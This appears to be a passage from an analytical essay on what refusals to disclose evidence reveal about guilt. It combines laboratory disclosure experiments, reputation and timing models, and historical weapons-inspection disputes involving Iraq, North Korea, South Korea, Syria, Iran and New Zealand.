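Receivers were less astute. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, higher than the 2.25 in the one-number game, and it was about the same whether or not they could see the other number. Yet when senders showed only one number, the hidden number was no higher than the one shown 87% of the time. Senders had overestimated the receivers' suspicion and disclosed more than was in their interest.

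A state that admits inspectors to some sites, as Iran has at Bushehr, clearly does not object to all inspections. Its refusal elsewhere must have a more specific reason, which could still be innocent.

A party with plenty of evidence may not need to refuse anything. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this with 414 subjects in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Each sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw the letters on balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn but only 10% in the yellow one. Senders wanted receivers to think the urn was red, and could show them one ball or three, depending on the version of the experiment.

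When the computer drew only as many balls as senders could show, senders hid about a third of them. When it drew 10 or 50 balls, senders almost always showed as many as they were allowed, because they had good ones to choose from. Receivers were too optimistic, overestimating the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points after seeing nothing and by about 5 to 12 points after seeing a selection. The errors were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

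Receivers partly allowed for selection. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% if that ball was the only one drawn, but at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. They should have lowered the second estimate further, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time.

Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62 when ten balls were drawn, but brought no improvement when 50 were drawn. By analogy, inspectors may learn a good deal from three sites that a host picks from ten but almost nothing from three that it picks from 50, even though the host has refused no request. Inspectors can avoid this problem by choosing the sites themselves.

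Some senders gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. In the version with a single ball, 18% of senders fell into a group that tended to hide an A when the urn was yellow. Partly for this reason, forcing everyone to disclose would have helped receivers very little. In a simulation by Farina and colleagues, forced disclosure raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.34 at best.

### Shoppers, diners and film audiences

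In real markets, sellers of good products tend to disclose first. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressings before and after US law required nutrition labels. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and the fattest lost significant sales once they had to carry labels.

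So unraveling had stopped partway, but shoppers were not necessarily naive. Even if they had judged unlabelled dressings correctly on average, the highest-fat ones would still have lost sales when labels set them apart from the rest.

The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is similarly ambiguous. Many restaurants did not post their grades until they had to. Los Angeles began requiring it in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene then improved and food-related illness fell. If diners had already treated a missing grade as a bad one, restaurants would have had reason to clean up and post their grades earlier. But Harbaugh and To suggest that even restaurants with an A might have chosen not to post it out of false modesty, for fear of looking anxious.

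Films provide more direct evidence of misplaced trust. Studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until its release. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), as reported by Jin and colleagues, found that these films tend to be worse and that audiences do not fully realise it. Investors may likewise trust companies too much when they apply only a small markdown to those without earnings forecasts, or the small markdown may be correct because companies have so many reasons for silence.

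### How misreading changes who refuses

In the number game, a trusting receiver is wrong. When disclosure is costly, trust also changes who stays silent, which can make the trust more accurate.

In the secrecy example, the prior probability of a violation is 20%, and compliant parties could lose up to 0.8 by disclosing. Suppose several governments judge each refusal, and the refusing party loses the average of the probabilities they assign to a violation. Most of the governments apply Bayes' rule. The rest either ignore the refusal and stay at 20%, like the most naive receivers in the laboratory, or treat it as proof of a violation.

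| Governments judging the refusal | Compliant parties that refuse | True probability of violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All apply Bayes' rule | 65%, 10% or 0% | 28%, 72% or 100% |
| 30% ignore refusals | 69% | 27% |
| 30% treat refusals as proof | 0% | 100% |

A minority of biased governments can therefore determine which equilibrium occurs. If more than a quarter of governments ignore refusals, the loss from refusing is no longer large enough to make compliant parties with valuable secrets disclose, so the harsh equilibrium disappears. The trusting governments are then nearly right, because most refusals come from compliant parties. If more than a fifth of governments treat refusals as proof of a violation, every compliant party discloses, which makes the suspicious governments right. With a maximum loss of 2, the suspicious governments would still be wrong, because many compliant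 parties would refuse anyway.

### Whether governments make the same mistakes

Inspectorates and intelligence agencies might be less trusting than students, because they can study one country for years and know that it may be hiding something. But expertise may not be enough. Receivers in the experiments corrected their errors through prompt feedback, round after round, while a government may see only a few refusals from a given state and learn the truth decades later or never. Higher stakes may not help either, judging by the receivers who played for ten times the money.

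Without feedback, governments could also err towards too much suspicion, as they did over Iraq. The number game could not easily detect this error, because receivers could be too suspicious only by guessing below the true average of 1.73, and the lowest possible guess was 1. Receivers also had no innocent explanation to overlook, since senders had no reason to hide a number except that it was low. A government has to estimate how much disclosure would harm even an innocent rival, and if its estimate is too low, it will read too much into a refusal. A failure to think through the other side's motives could therefore explain both the students' excessive trust and governments' excessive suspicion.

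Governments also have different incentives from the receivers, who lost the same amount whether they guessed too high or too low by a given distance. A government may think it much worse to miss a hidden bomb than to suspect an innocent state, so it may impose sanctions even when it believes a violation is unlikely. Harsh treatment of a refusal therefore does not show that officials have misread it.

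The few people who make such decisions also discuss them with one another, which could correct one official's mistake or spread it to the rest. Voters and other distant audiences are probably more like the laboratory receivers, so a refusal could look worse to the officials handling a dispute than to the public.

An experiment could test this by giving the same task to former inspectors, diplomats and intelligence analysts and to a group of students. In each round, a sender would be either compliant or violating and would accept or refuse an inspection. Compliant senders would lose real money by accepting. The loss would be small in some rounds (C = 0.5 in the secrecy example) and large in others (C = 2). After each refusal, participants would estimate the probability of a violation and earn more money for more accurate estimates. They would then decide whether to impose a penalty, losing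 more for letting a violator go than for punishing a compliant sender.

The researchers would compare the stated probabilities with the share of refusing senders who were violating. They would need to test both cheap and expensive disclosure. When disclosure is cheap, nearly every refusal should come from a violator, so the experiment could detect too much trust but hardly any excess suspicion. When disclosure is expensive, the correct answer should be close to 22%, so the experiment could detect excess suspicion. Participants who gave about the same high probability in both conditions would be overlooking the cost of disclosure.

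The researchers could also describe the sender to some participants as a rival state and to others as an ally, with the same payoffs and 20% prior. If experts gave higher probabilities for the rival, hostility would be distorting their judgement. Some participants could answer in teams, and some could learn the truth after every round while others learned it only at the end. Learning it only at the end is closer to the position of a real inspectorate.

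## Whether repeated refusals say more than one

A government that turns inspectors away ten times looks guiltier than one that does so once. How much guiltier it should look depends on whether compliant governments that refuse repeatedly have the same reason each time.

In the first worked example, 90% of violating parties and 30% of compliant ones refused, so one refusal raised the probability of a violation from 20% to 43%. Suppose the verifier asks again and every party decides for reasons unrelated to its first decision. A second refusal also has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 69%. A third would raise it to 87%.

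Now suppose that any party that refuses once always refuses again, and that compliant parties do so because they are protecting the same lasting secret. The verifier could then have predicted every later refusal from the first, whichever kind of party it faced, so the probability stays at 43% however many times the party refuses.

Most cases lie somewhere in between, and the second refusal then has its own likelihood ratio:

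likelihood ratio of a second refusal = (share of violating refusers that refuse again) ÷ (share of compliant refusers that refuse again)

If violators that refuse once always do so again, the results are:

| Compliant refusers that refuse again | Likelihood ratio of the second refusal | Probability of violation after two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 50% |
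| 100% | 1 | 43% |

Lasting secrets also limit what a long series of refusals can show. Out of 1,000 parties, 180 violators and 240 compliant parties refuse the first request. Suppose 160 of those compliant parties have a lasting secret and the other 80 have a temporary reason, such as building work or an election. If the verifier keeps asking, the 80 eventually agree, leaving 180 violators and 160 compliant parties who still refuse. The probability that a party still refusing is a violator is then 53%, and further refusals will not raise it.

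The number of refusals also depends on how often the accuser asks. If the accuser asks ten times to see the same design office, a single secret there could explain all ten refusals. That secret would give the party no reason to refuse soil samples from a site elsewhere, so refusing those as well is much closer to independent evidence.

### Refusing now to be left alone later

A party that expects more requests may refuse the first one to discourage the rest. Economists studied this kind of behaviour in Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a shop with branches in many towns faces a possible competitor in each. Fighting a competitor costs the shop more than tolerating it. The shop has no reason to fight in the last town, so it has no reputation to protect in the town before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. But real firms fight early competitors. Kreps and Wilson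 (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained this by assuming that competitors are slightly unsure what the shop wants.

In an inspection version, different governments can each ask a party, in turn, to admit inspectors. Refusing is worse for the party than agreeing, but it would much rather not be asked. Each government asks only if it thinks the party is more likely than not to agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the party refuses on principle, whatever the consequences. An ordinary party can then gain by imitating a principled one, because agreeing even once would show that it is ordinary and lead all the remaining governments to ask.

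With these preferences, a government deciding whether to make the last possible request gives up only if it thinks the party is at least 50% likely to be principled. This threshold halves for each further request still to come. With seven requests left it is below 1%, so even the tiny initial chance that the party is principled deters governments from asking.

An early refusal in this model reveals very little, because ordinary and principled parties both refuse. Towards the end, ordinary parties start to give in, so the remaining refusals come more and more from principled ones. Even those refusals are evidence only of stubbornness, and a compliant party may be as stubborn as a violator.

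In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) likewise found that a firm threatened by several competitors may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because doing so builds a reputation that deters the others. By the same logic, a compliant state might refuse an inspection that would have helped it if it expects more intrusive ones to follow. The tactic doesn't work against an accuser that wants refusals and will therefore keep asking.

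### What one consent leads others to expect

Companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to publish forecasts. *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) found that a company that discloses information implicitly commits to disclosing similar information in future. Investors who have seen one forecast will wonder why there isn't another. Companies are therefore less willing to start disclosing, especially if they have a long history of not disclosing.

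This effect could be large. In the secrecy example, when compliant parties could lose at most 0.5 by disclosing, all of them accepted a single inspection, and a refusal proved a violation. Now suppose that accepting one inspection means accepting four more, each with the same loss, while refusing brings a single lasting loss of reputation. The largest loss from disclosure rises to 2.5, so most compliant parties refuse, and a refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 20% to 21%. A first refusal by a state that has never opened its sites is therefore weaker evidence than one by a state that has opened them for years. The verifier can make the first state's refusal stronger evidence by promising that a visit will set no precedent, if the state believes the promise.

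*Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) studies senders who repeatedly decide whether to disclose and who, as in Dye's model, may have nothing to disclose. A reputation for saying little makes receivers less sceptical of a sender's other silences, past or future, so hiding bad news works better. To gain that reputation, some senders conceal good news too, and some disclose a little bad news while concealing good news. Grubb applies the model to Google, which did not give analysts quarterly earnings guidance, and to Tony Blair, who kept a son's vaccine record private during Britain's scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

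In the earlier version of Dye's model, compliance records ran from 0 to 1, a quarter of parties had no evidence, and the verifier estimated a silent party's record at 1/3. Suppose that half of all parties always have evidence and the other half have it only half the time. A party that discloses this year looks like one that usually has evidence, so if it is silent next year, the verifier will estimate its record at about 0.29. If it stays silent this year, that estimate will be about 0.37. A party with a record of 0.35 would gain less than 0.02 by disclosing now, which is less than it can expect to gain next year from having stayed silent. It therefore stays silent even though its record is better than the verifier estimates.

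Bird (2018) found that when disclosure costs are private and companies decide repeatedly whether to disclose, low-cost companies disclose more often than they otherwise would and high-cost companies less often. A long record of refusals may therefore mainly show that a party's secrets are costly to reveal. But if costs vary widely and are low on average, the prospect of future decisions can lead companies to disclose everything.

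### When a late answer looks better

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two pieces of news about a company and wants a high share price on two dates. Investors interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, even though the timing of the news is unrelated to the company's value. When a manager publishes one excellent result early, investors suspect that the manager is hiding a mediocre one. They have less reason to suspect this when the excellent result appears later, because a manager who already had the mediocre result would probably have published it at the earlier date instead of saying nothing.

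So a state that produces good records late hasn't necessarily been hiding worse ones. But the model applies only when news arrives over time and outsiders can't see it arrive, so a state can't use it to justify keeping inspectors out of a building.

Silence can become a good sign if the law punishes parties for hiding bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads companies to announce less good news. If a state must report every accident at its nuclear plants or pay a heavy penalty, the absence of reports is mildly reassuring. This applies to silence when nobody has asked a question, and refusing a direct request under the same law would still look bad.

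### Playing for time

A violator may refuse only to gain time. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) brings together models of "playing for time", in which an operator that breaks the rules tries to delay detection as long as possible. In a 2005 model by Avenhaus and Canty, inspectors check a plant once during the year and again at the end. The operator can start cheating at the beginning of the year or wait until after the first inspection.

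If inspections never miss a violation, the inspectors should hold the interim inspection at midyear. The violator then has six months before it is caught, whether it starts at the beginning of the year or just after that inspection. If the interim inspection misses 40% of violations, they should hold it after four and a half months, and the violator then has an average of seven and a half months. These figures assume no false alarms. The inspectors gain nothing by keeping the date secret.

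The operator can't refuse in this model, but the model shows what a refusal would be worth. A violator that turned away the midyear inspectors could cheat undetected for twelve months instead of six. Suppose the loss from being caught equals the gain from nine months of undetected cheating. Cheating then leaves the violator worse off if the midyear inspection takes place, but better off if it can refuse that inspection without penalty. A compliant operator gains nothing from the extra six months.

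How much a violator gains from a delay also depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that converting material into the metal parts of a bomb would take a state from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Two weeks without inspectors could be long enough to convert plutonium, but would cover only a small part of the time needed for low-enriched uranium.

A refusal just before evidence could vanish is therefore more suspicious than one at another time. Suppose inspectors ask to visit a building every month, and the owner will demolish it in July. Over the year, 30% of compliant parties refuse one visit, in a random month, so 2.5% refuse in June. Of violators, 90% refuse one visit, half of them in June. A June refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 82%. A refusal in any other month raises it only to 29%.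 If the same shares of each group instead refused every visit under a standing policy, the timing would provide no evidence and the probability would be 43%.

A country that fears an air strike, as Iran does, may also have its strongest innocent reasons to refuse just when a violator would most want to move its material. The verifier can test whether the reasons are innocent by asking the country to preserve the evidence, for example by letting inspectors seal the building from outside. A seal reveals none of the secrets inside but removes most of what a violator would gain from the delay.

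### A policy of never answering

The US Navy has long refused to confirm or deny whether any of its ships carries nuclear weapons. This policy led to a dispute with New Zealand, which elected a Labour government under David Lange in July 1984. According to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, the new government required confirmation that a ship was neither nuclear-armed nor nuclear-powered before it could dock. Of the two, the Navy kept only weapons secret. According to Young (1986), about one-third of its combat ships were nuclear-powered.

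In late 1984 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan* to New Zealand. It chose an older ship, hoping New Zealand would think it unlikely to be nuclear-armed, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*. But the ship's launchers could fire conventional or nuclear-tipped torpedoes, and the Navy would not say which kind was on board, as The Virginian-Pilot reported ten years later. New Zealand refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

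Here the United States was the inspected party and New Zealand the verifier. Suppose that 20 of 100 ships that could carry nuclear weapons did carry them. If the Navy refuses to say whether any of the 100 is armed, its silence about the *Buchanan* has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the ship is armed stays at 20%. New Zealand wanted an assurance that the ship was unarmed, and a policy of silence could not lower that probability. It could therefore turn the ship away without finding the silence suspicious.

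Suppose the Navy had made an exception and said that the *Buchanan* was unarmed. That alone would hardly change the odds for the other ships, since 20 of the remaining 99 would be armed. But the denial would do harm by changing what everyone expects the Navy to do for an unarmed ship. The next country could ask for the same assurance, and the Navy could no longer reply that it never answers. If it then reassured every country that received an unarmed ship, it would eventually deny that 80 ships were armed, and its silence would identify the other 20.

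The Navy also has to be careful about which ships it sends, because sending only ships without nuclear weapons to anti-nuclear countries would reveal what it refuses to say. It took a small step toward this when it picked the *Buchanan* because the ship looked harmless.

Such a policy does the most harm when the truth is innocent and would settle a dispute. The United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in 1986, and sanctions lasted more than 25 years, according to ADST, a US diplomatic oral history site. Some other nuclear-free countries had admitted American ships without an assurance, according to The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Cuts-Off Military Ties With New Zealand*, so giving New Zealand an assurance could have caused trouble elsewhere. As in the reputation models, a refusal that is harmful to a party in one place can protect it in others.

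The American destroyer USS *Sampson* finally visited New Zealand in November 2016. The United States had still not said whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, but New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, was confident that this one did not, as The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Accepts First U.S. Warship in Thirty Years* reported. The silence was as uninformative as it had been in 1985, but the prior probability that a visiting ship was carrying nuclear weapons was much lower, because the United States had announced in 1991 that it was removing tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships.

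A party that claims to have such a policy should be able to show that it adopted the policy before the dispute and has kept to it even when answering would have helped its case. The policy must also depend on the subject of the question and never on the answer.

### Patterns that should raise suspicion

A state that refuses selectively cannot use a general policy as its excuse. If it opens nine storage sites and refuses to open a tenth that looks much the same, it needs a reason that applies only to the tenth, though that reason may still be innocent.

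A refusal after new evidence is also a bad sign if the party had agreed to similar requests before. Suppose a state has let inspectors visit a workshop twice. A defector then says that the workshop contains banned equipment, which raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 40%, and the state refuses a third visit. If 50% of violators but only 5% of compliant parties would start refusing at this point, the refusal raises the probability to 87%. Had the state refused every visit from the start, the defector's report would still raise the probability of a violation, but another refusal would add little. A compliant state could also start refusing because the report showed that foreign spies were watching the workshop, and the 5% has to include such cases.

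Repeated refusals can be stronger evidence than one if the state's reasons change. A state that always cites the same lasting secret is making only one claim, so in the opening example the probability stays at 43% however often it refuses. If it blames building work, then a missing official, then a security alert, the verifier must believe in three unrelated obstacles. Three independent refusals would raise the probability to 87%. But officials who are forbidden even to mention a secret might invent several excuses to protect it. The verifier can learn more by helping to remove each obstacle, for example by waiting for the building work to finish, and seeing whether the state then lets inspectors in.

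## Whether states that obstructed weapons inspections were violating

It later became clear whether some refusing states had been hiding something, because a government fell, an official defected, the state confessed or, in Iraq, an invading army searched the country. These cases give a rough check on how often refusing states had something to hide. The table lists ten episodes since 1991 in which a state refused or obstructed requests about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

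| State and date | What inspectors wanted | How the state refused | What came out later | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–95 | A full account of banned weapons and access to any site | Lied in declarations, blocked teams, moved equipment | Secret uranium enrichment, biological weapons, undeclared chemical weapons | Very firmly: equipment, documents, confessions |
| Iraq, 1998–2003 | Security and presidential sites, proof of disarmament | Kept inspectors out until 2002, then answered incompletely | No stockpiles or active programme, but missiles with too long a range | Very firmly: a search of the whole country |
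| North Korea, 1993 | Two suspected nuclear waste sites | Called them military and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A false plutonium declaration | Firmly, but not the amount of plutonium |
| North Korea, 1998–99 | Tunnels at Kumchang-ri | Demanded payment, then let Americans in | Empty tunnels | Firmly, for that site |
| South Korea, 2002–03 | Laser laboratories | Put off visits and sampling | About 0.2 grams of secretly enriched uranium | Firmly: its own declaration, which the IAEA checked |
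| Syria, 2008–24 | Records, debris and three sites linked to a bombed building | Called them military and stopped answering | An undeclared reactor, a fuel plant and 73 tonnes of uranium | Very firmly |
| Iran, 2003 | Samples from a workshop in Tehran | Delayed for months and renovated the building | Secret centrifuge tests | Firmly: samples and a confession |
| Iran, 2012–15 | A building at the Parchin military base | Refused for over three years and altered the site | Probably explosives tests for a weapons programme | Moderately |
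| Iran, 2020 | Two undeclared sites | Refused for seven months | Traces of processed uranium | Firmly |
| Iran, 2025–26 | The bombed sites and a new enrichment plant | Made access depend on an end to military threats | Unknown | |

### Iraq while it was still hiding weapons work

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest. Iraq's first declaration left out a large secret effort to enrich uranium. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted the enrichment effort within weeks. That September, it held another team in a Baghdad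 car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents about bomb design.

Around the same time, after inspectors had caught his government lying, Saddam Hussein had Iraq's remaining weapons destroyed in secret and without documentation, according to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. As a result, Iraq could not later prove that they were gone. It said that it had no weapons and challenged the inspectors to prove it wrong. This was largely true of the chemical stocks, but for four years Iraq falsely denied its biological programme.

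In July 1995, under pressure from UNSCOM, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but not that it had put them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

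Obstruction in these years was a reliable sign that Iraq was hiding something, but a poor guide to what it was hiding. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year and had probably disposed of its biological ones by 1992. For most of the period, Iraqi officials were hiding records, equipment, a biological plant that they passed off as an animal feed factory, and the fact that they had lied earlier. Iraq was violating its obligations, but an inspector who took each act of obstruction as a sign of usable weapons would usually have been wrong.

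### Iraq after the weapons had gone

By 1998 UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq had hidden documents and equipment, which led it to the presidential compounds and the security services. The units that had moved this material also guarded Saddam, so the inspectors wanted the same information about those units that anyone planning a coup would have wanted.

Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in October 1998. In December, American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox, hitting security headquarters as well as suspected weapons sites. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, judge that the operation was counterproductive. Inspectors did not return for almost four years. In January 1999, after the inspections had collapsed, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the inspection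 teams as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam, not because it had something to hide. This explanation is persuasive for 1998 because of the spying, but much weaker for 1991, when Iraq was hiding an enrichment programme from newly arrived inspectors.

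Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that could fly beyond the permitted 150 km, and Iraq began to destroy them. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

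The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It found a few old chemical munitions and some undeclared laboratories, and it reported that Saddam had wanted to restart weapons work once sanctions ended. It based its finding about Saddam's intentions largely on interviews with former officials, because it found no written plan.

Few analysts had expected this, even in countries that opposed the war. Some historians, as Stieb (2023) explains in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, think that nearly a decade of obstruction had made it reasonable to believe Saddam meant to resume production. That belief was reasonable in 1998, but by March 2003 governments also had the results of hundreds of inspections. The governments that gave these results more weight than Iraq's missing paperwork came closer to the truth. Rice inferred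 that Iraq had "something to hide," and it did hide parts of its past, but she was wrong about its arsenal.

The inspectorates themselves disagreed. Koch and colleagues note that UNSCOM's last chairman stressed Iraq's failures to comply, while the head of the IAEA stressed its compliance. They suggest one reason was that Iraq had become more open about its nuclear programme after Kamel defected. If so, each inspectorate may have judged correctly from what it had seen.

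### Why Iraq did not come clean

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had no good option, because both further revelations about weapons and continued denial made the Security Council unlikely to lift sanctions. Braut-Hegghammer's talk *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), which draws on Iraqi records and those of the UN inspectors, explains that the danger grew as war approached, because admitting to past deception would have strengthened the case for an invasion.

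Suppose a government values an end to sanctions at 10 and loses 2 by admitting a past lie. It then gains from confessing only if a confession raises the chance of relief by more than 20 percentage points. If it puts that chance at 5% if it keeps denying and 10% if it confesses, it will keep denying. The calculation is the same whether or not the government still has weapons, so a state that has secretly disarmed will refuse to disclose, just like a state that has kept its weapons.

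This means that refusal can be good evidence of a past violation and much weaker evidence of a present one. Take 100 states, of which 20 are armed, 20 were once armed but have secretly disarmed, and 60 have never been armed. If the first two groups each refuse inspections 90% of the time and the states that were never armed refuse 10% of the time, there are 42 refusals:

| History | States | Refusals |
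|---|---|---|
| Armed now | 20 | 18 |
| Secretly disarmed | 20 | 18 |
| Never armed | 60 | 6 |

A refusal raises the probability that a state has ever been armed from 40% to 86%, but raises the probability that it is armed now only from 20% to 43%. In 2003 many people treated good evidence that Iraq had lied as equally good evidence that it still had weapons.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that the leadership had far more trouble making its subordinates cooperate than outsiders realised, even as war approached. Officials disagreed about what to disclose, and people who had spent years hiding things had reason to doubt that it was safe to stop. In January 2003 inspectors found about 3,000 pages on uranium enrichment and related work in a scientist's home. A find like that could come from one employee keeping old papers, though outsiders could easily take it as proof of central direction. The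 models in this literature treat the inspected party as a single decision maker, so they leave out the possibility that a government has decided to comply but appears to refuse because its subordinates do not cooperate.

The rival explanation is deterrence by doubt, and most of the direct support for it comes from interviews after the invasion. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the US reaction to his keeping inspectors out. According to his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam had told colleagues that Iraq had no banned weapons, but refused to remove all doubt because Israel might then attack. The Iraq Survey Group also thought fear of Iran had shaped his policy.

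Records from the time give this explanation less support. In captured recordings from the 1990s, Saddam complains to his advisers that Iraq has nothing left to hide and that the inspectors will never leave. The belief that Pauly traced, that compliance would not end sanctions, also appears in the recordings. Iraq spent years telling the world that it was disarmed, which fits poorly with a bluff, though a leader could deny having weapons and still be glad that Iran did not believe him. Prisoners also have a motive to make a disastrous policy sound deliberate when they explain it to their captors.

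Saddam told the FBI that inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do the most damage. This also does not quite describe a bluff, because Iraq would have had that concern even if everyone had known that it was disarmed. Coe and Vaynman's model describes the same concern. On balance, the captured records favour the cheater's dilemma, the fear of spies and the expectation of endless sanctions as explanations for Iraq's obstruction. Doubt about Iraq's weapons was probably more a by-product of the obstruction than its purpose.

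### North Korea's waste sites and its empty tunnels

North Korea obstructed two important requests in the 1990s. The suspicion behind the first was right and the suspicion behind the second was wrong.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. The agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. Satellite pictures from the United States suggested that two undeclared sites held waste from this work, and the waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

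The samples had already shown that North Korea's declaration was false, so the refusal added little on that point. It mattered more for estimating how much plutonium the country had. Because inspectors never sampled the waste, estimates at the time ranged from very little to enough for one or two bombs. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, does not show how much plutonium it had in 1993.

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or a plutonium plant at Kumchang-ri. North Korea denied it and reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. After months of talks, during which the United States promised more food aid, an American team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and was unsuitable for a reactor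 of the kind it had suspected. A second visit a year later found nothing new. North Korea had months to prepare for the first visit, but it almost certainly could not have removed an underground reactor hall in that time.

The Kumchang-ri case suggests an innocent motive for refusal that the disclosure models leave out. A state that knows a site is empty can profit from the accuser's suspicion by refusing access until it is paid. A verifier that pays for one visit also encourages the state to look suspicious elsewhere.

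The visit resolved the suspicions about the tunnels, but it did not establish that North Korea was complying elsewhere. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea's case is easy to overlook because the country is an American ally and the quantities of nuclear material were tiny. In 2002 and 2003, it put off IAEA requests to visit its laser laboratories and take samples there. It had signed the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' rights, but the protocol had not yet come into force.

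South Korea's Additional Protocol with the IAEA took effect in February 2004. That August, South Korea disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%. The government said they had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's inquiry also covered a plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. In November 2004, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, noting that the quantities were small and that there was no indication the experiments had continued.

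South Korea's refusal concealed a breach, because it should have reported the material, but anyone who had inferred a bomb programme from the refusal would have been badly wrong. The case also shows that a legal duty can lead a state to disclose, since South Korea disclosed the work within months of accepting a wider obligation to report.

### Syria

Syria comes closest to a clean test because inspectors can now compare what they concluded while it was refusing to cooperate with the facts, which took 18 years to emerge.

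In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had salvaged some equipment, then demolished and buried what was left. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Syria let inspectors see the cleared site once, in June 2008, and said that the building had been connected with missiles. It then refused to let them return or to give them access to the debris, the building's technical documents and three other locations that might be related. It argued that the sites were military, not nuclear, so it owed the agency nothing more. The IAEA replied that a site's military use did not limit its right of access, and repeatedly offered arrangements to protect sensitive information, which Syria did not accept.

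The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but it did not reach the same conclusion about the other three locations. For the building, it had physical evidence. The dimensions matched those of a North Korean reactor, the pumps and pipes could have cooled one, and soil samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable. After the bombing, Syria had also connected the pipes to a water treatment plant, which it claimed they had always served.

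For the three other locations, the IAEA had allegations and a refusal, and it said it could not assess them. In practice, it gave the refusal almost no weight of its own. Yukiya Amano, then its director general, said the agency had obtained enough information about the building despite Syria's lack of cooperation, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. According to a footnote in the 2011 report, absolute proof is impossible in such cases, and the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from everything available.

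Syria cooperated on another question in these years. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor in Damascus. After changing its story more than once, Syria let them visit a plant at Homs in April 2011, and the samples were consistent with its latest explanation. So of the two questions, Syria refused to answer only the one whose answer would have seriously harmed it.

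Syria began to give inspectors more access while Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Grossi met Assad in March 2024, and that June inspectors visited two of the three locations and took samples, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples from that year contained processed uranium.

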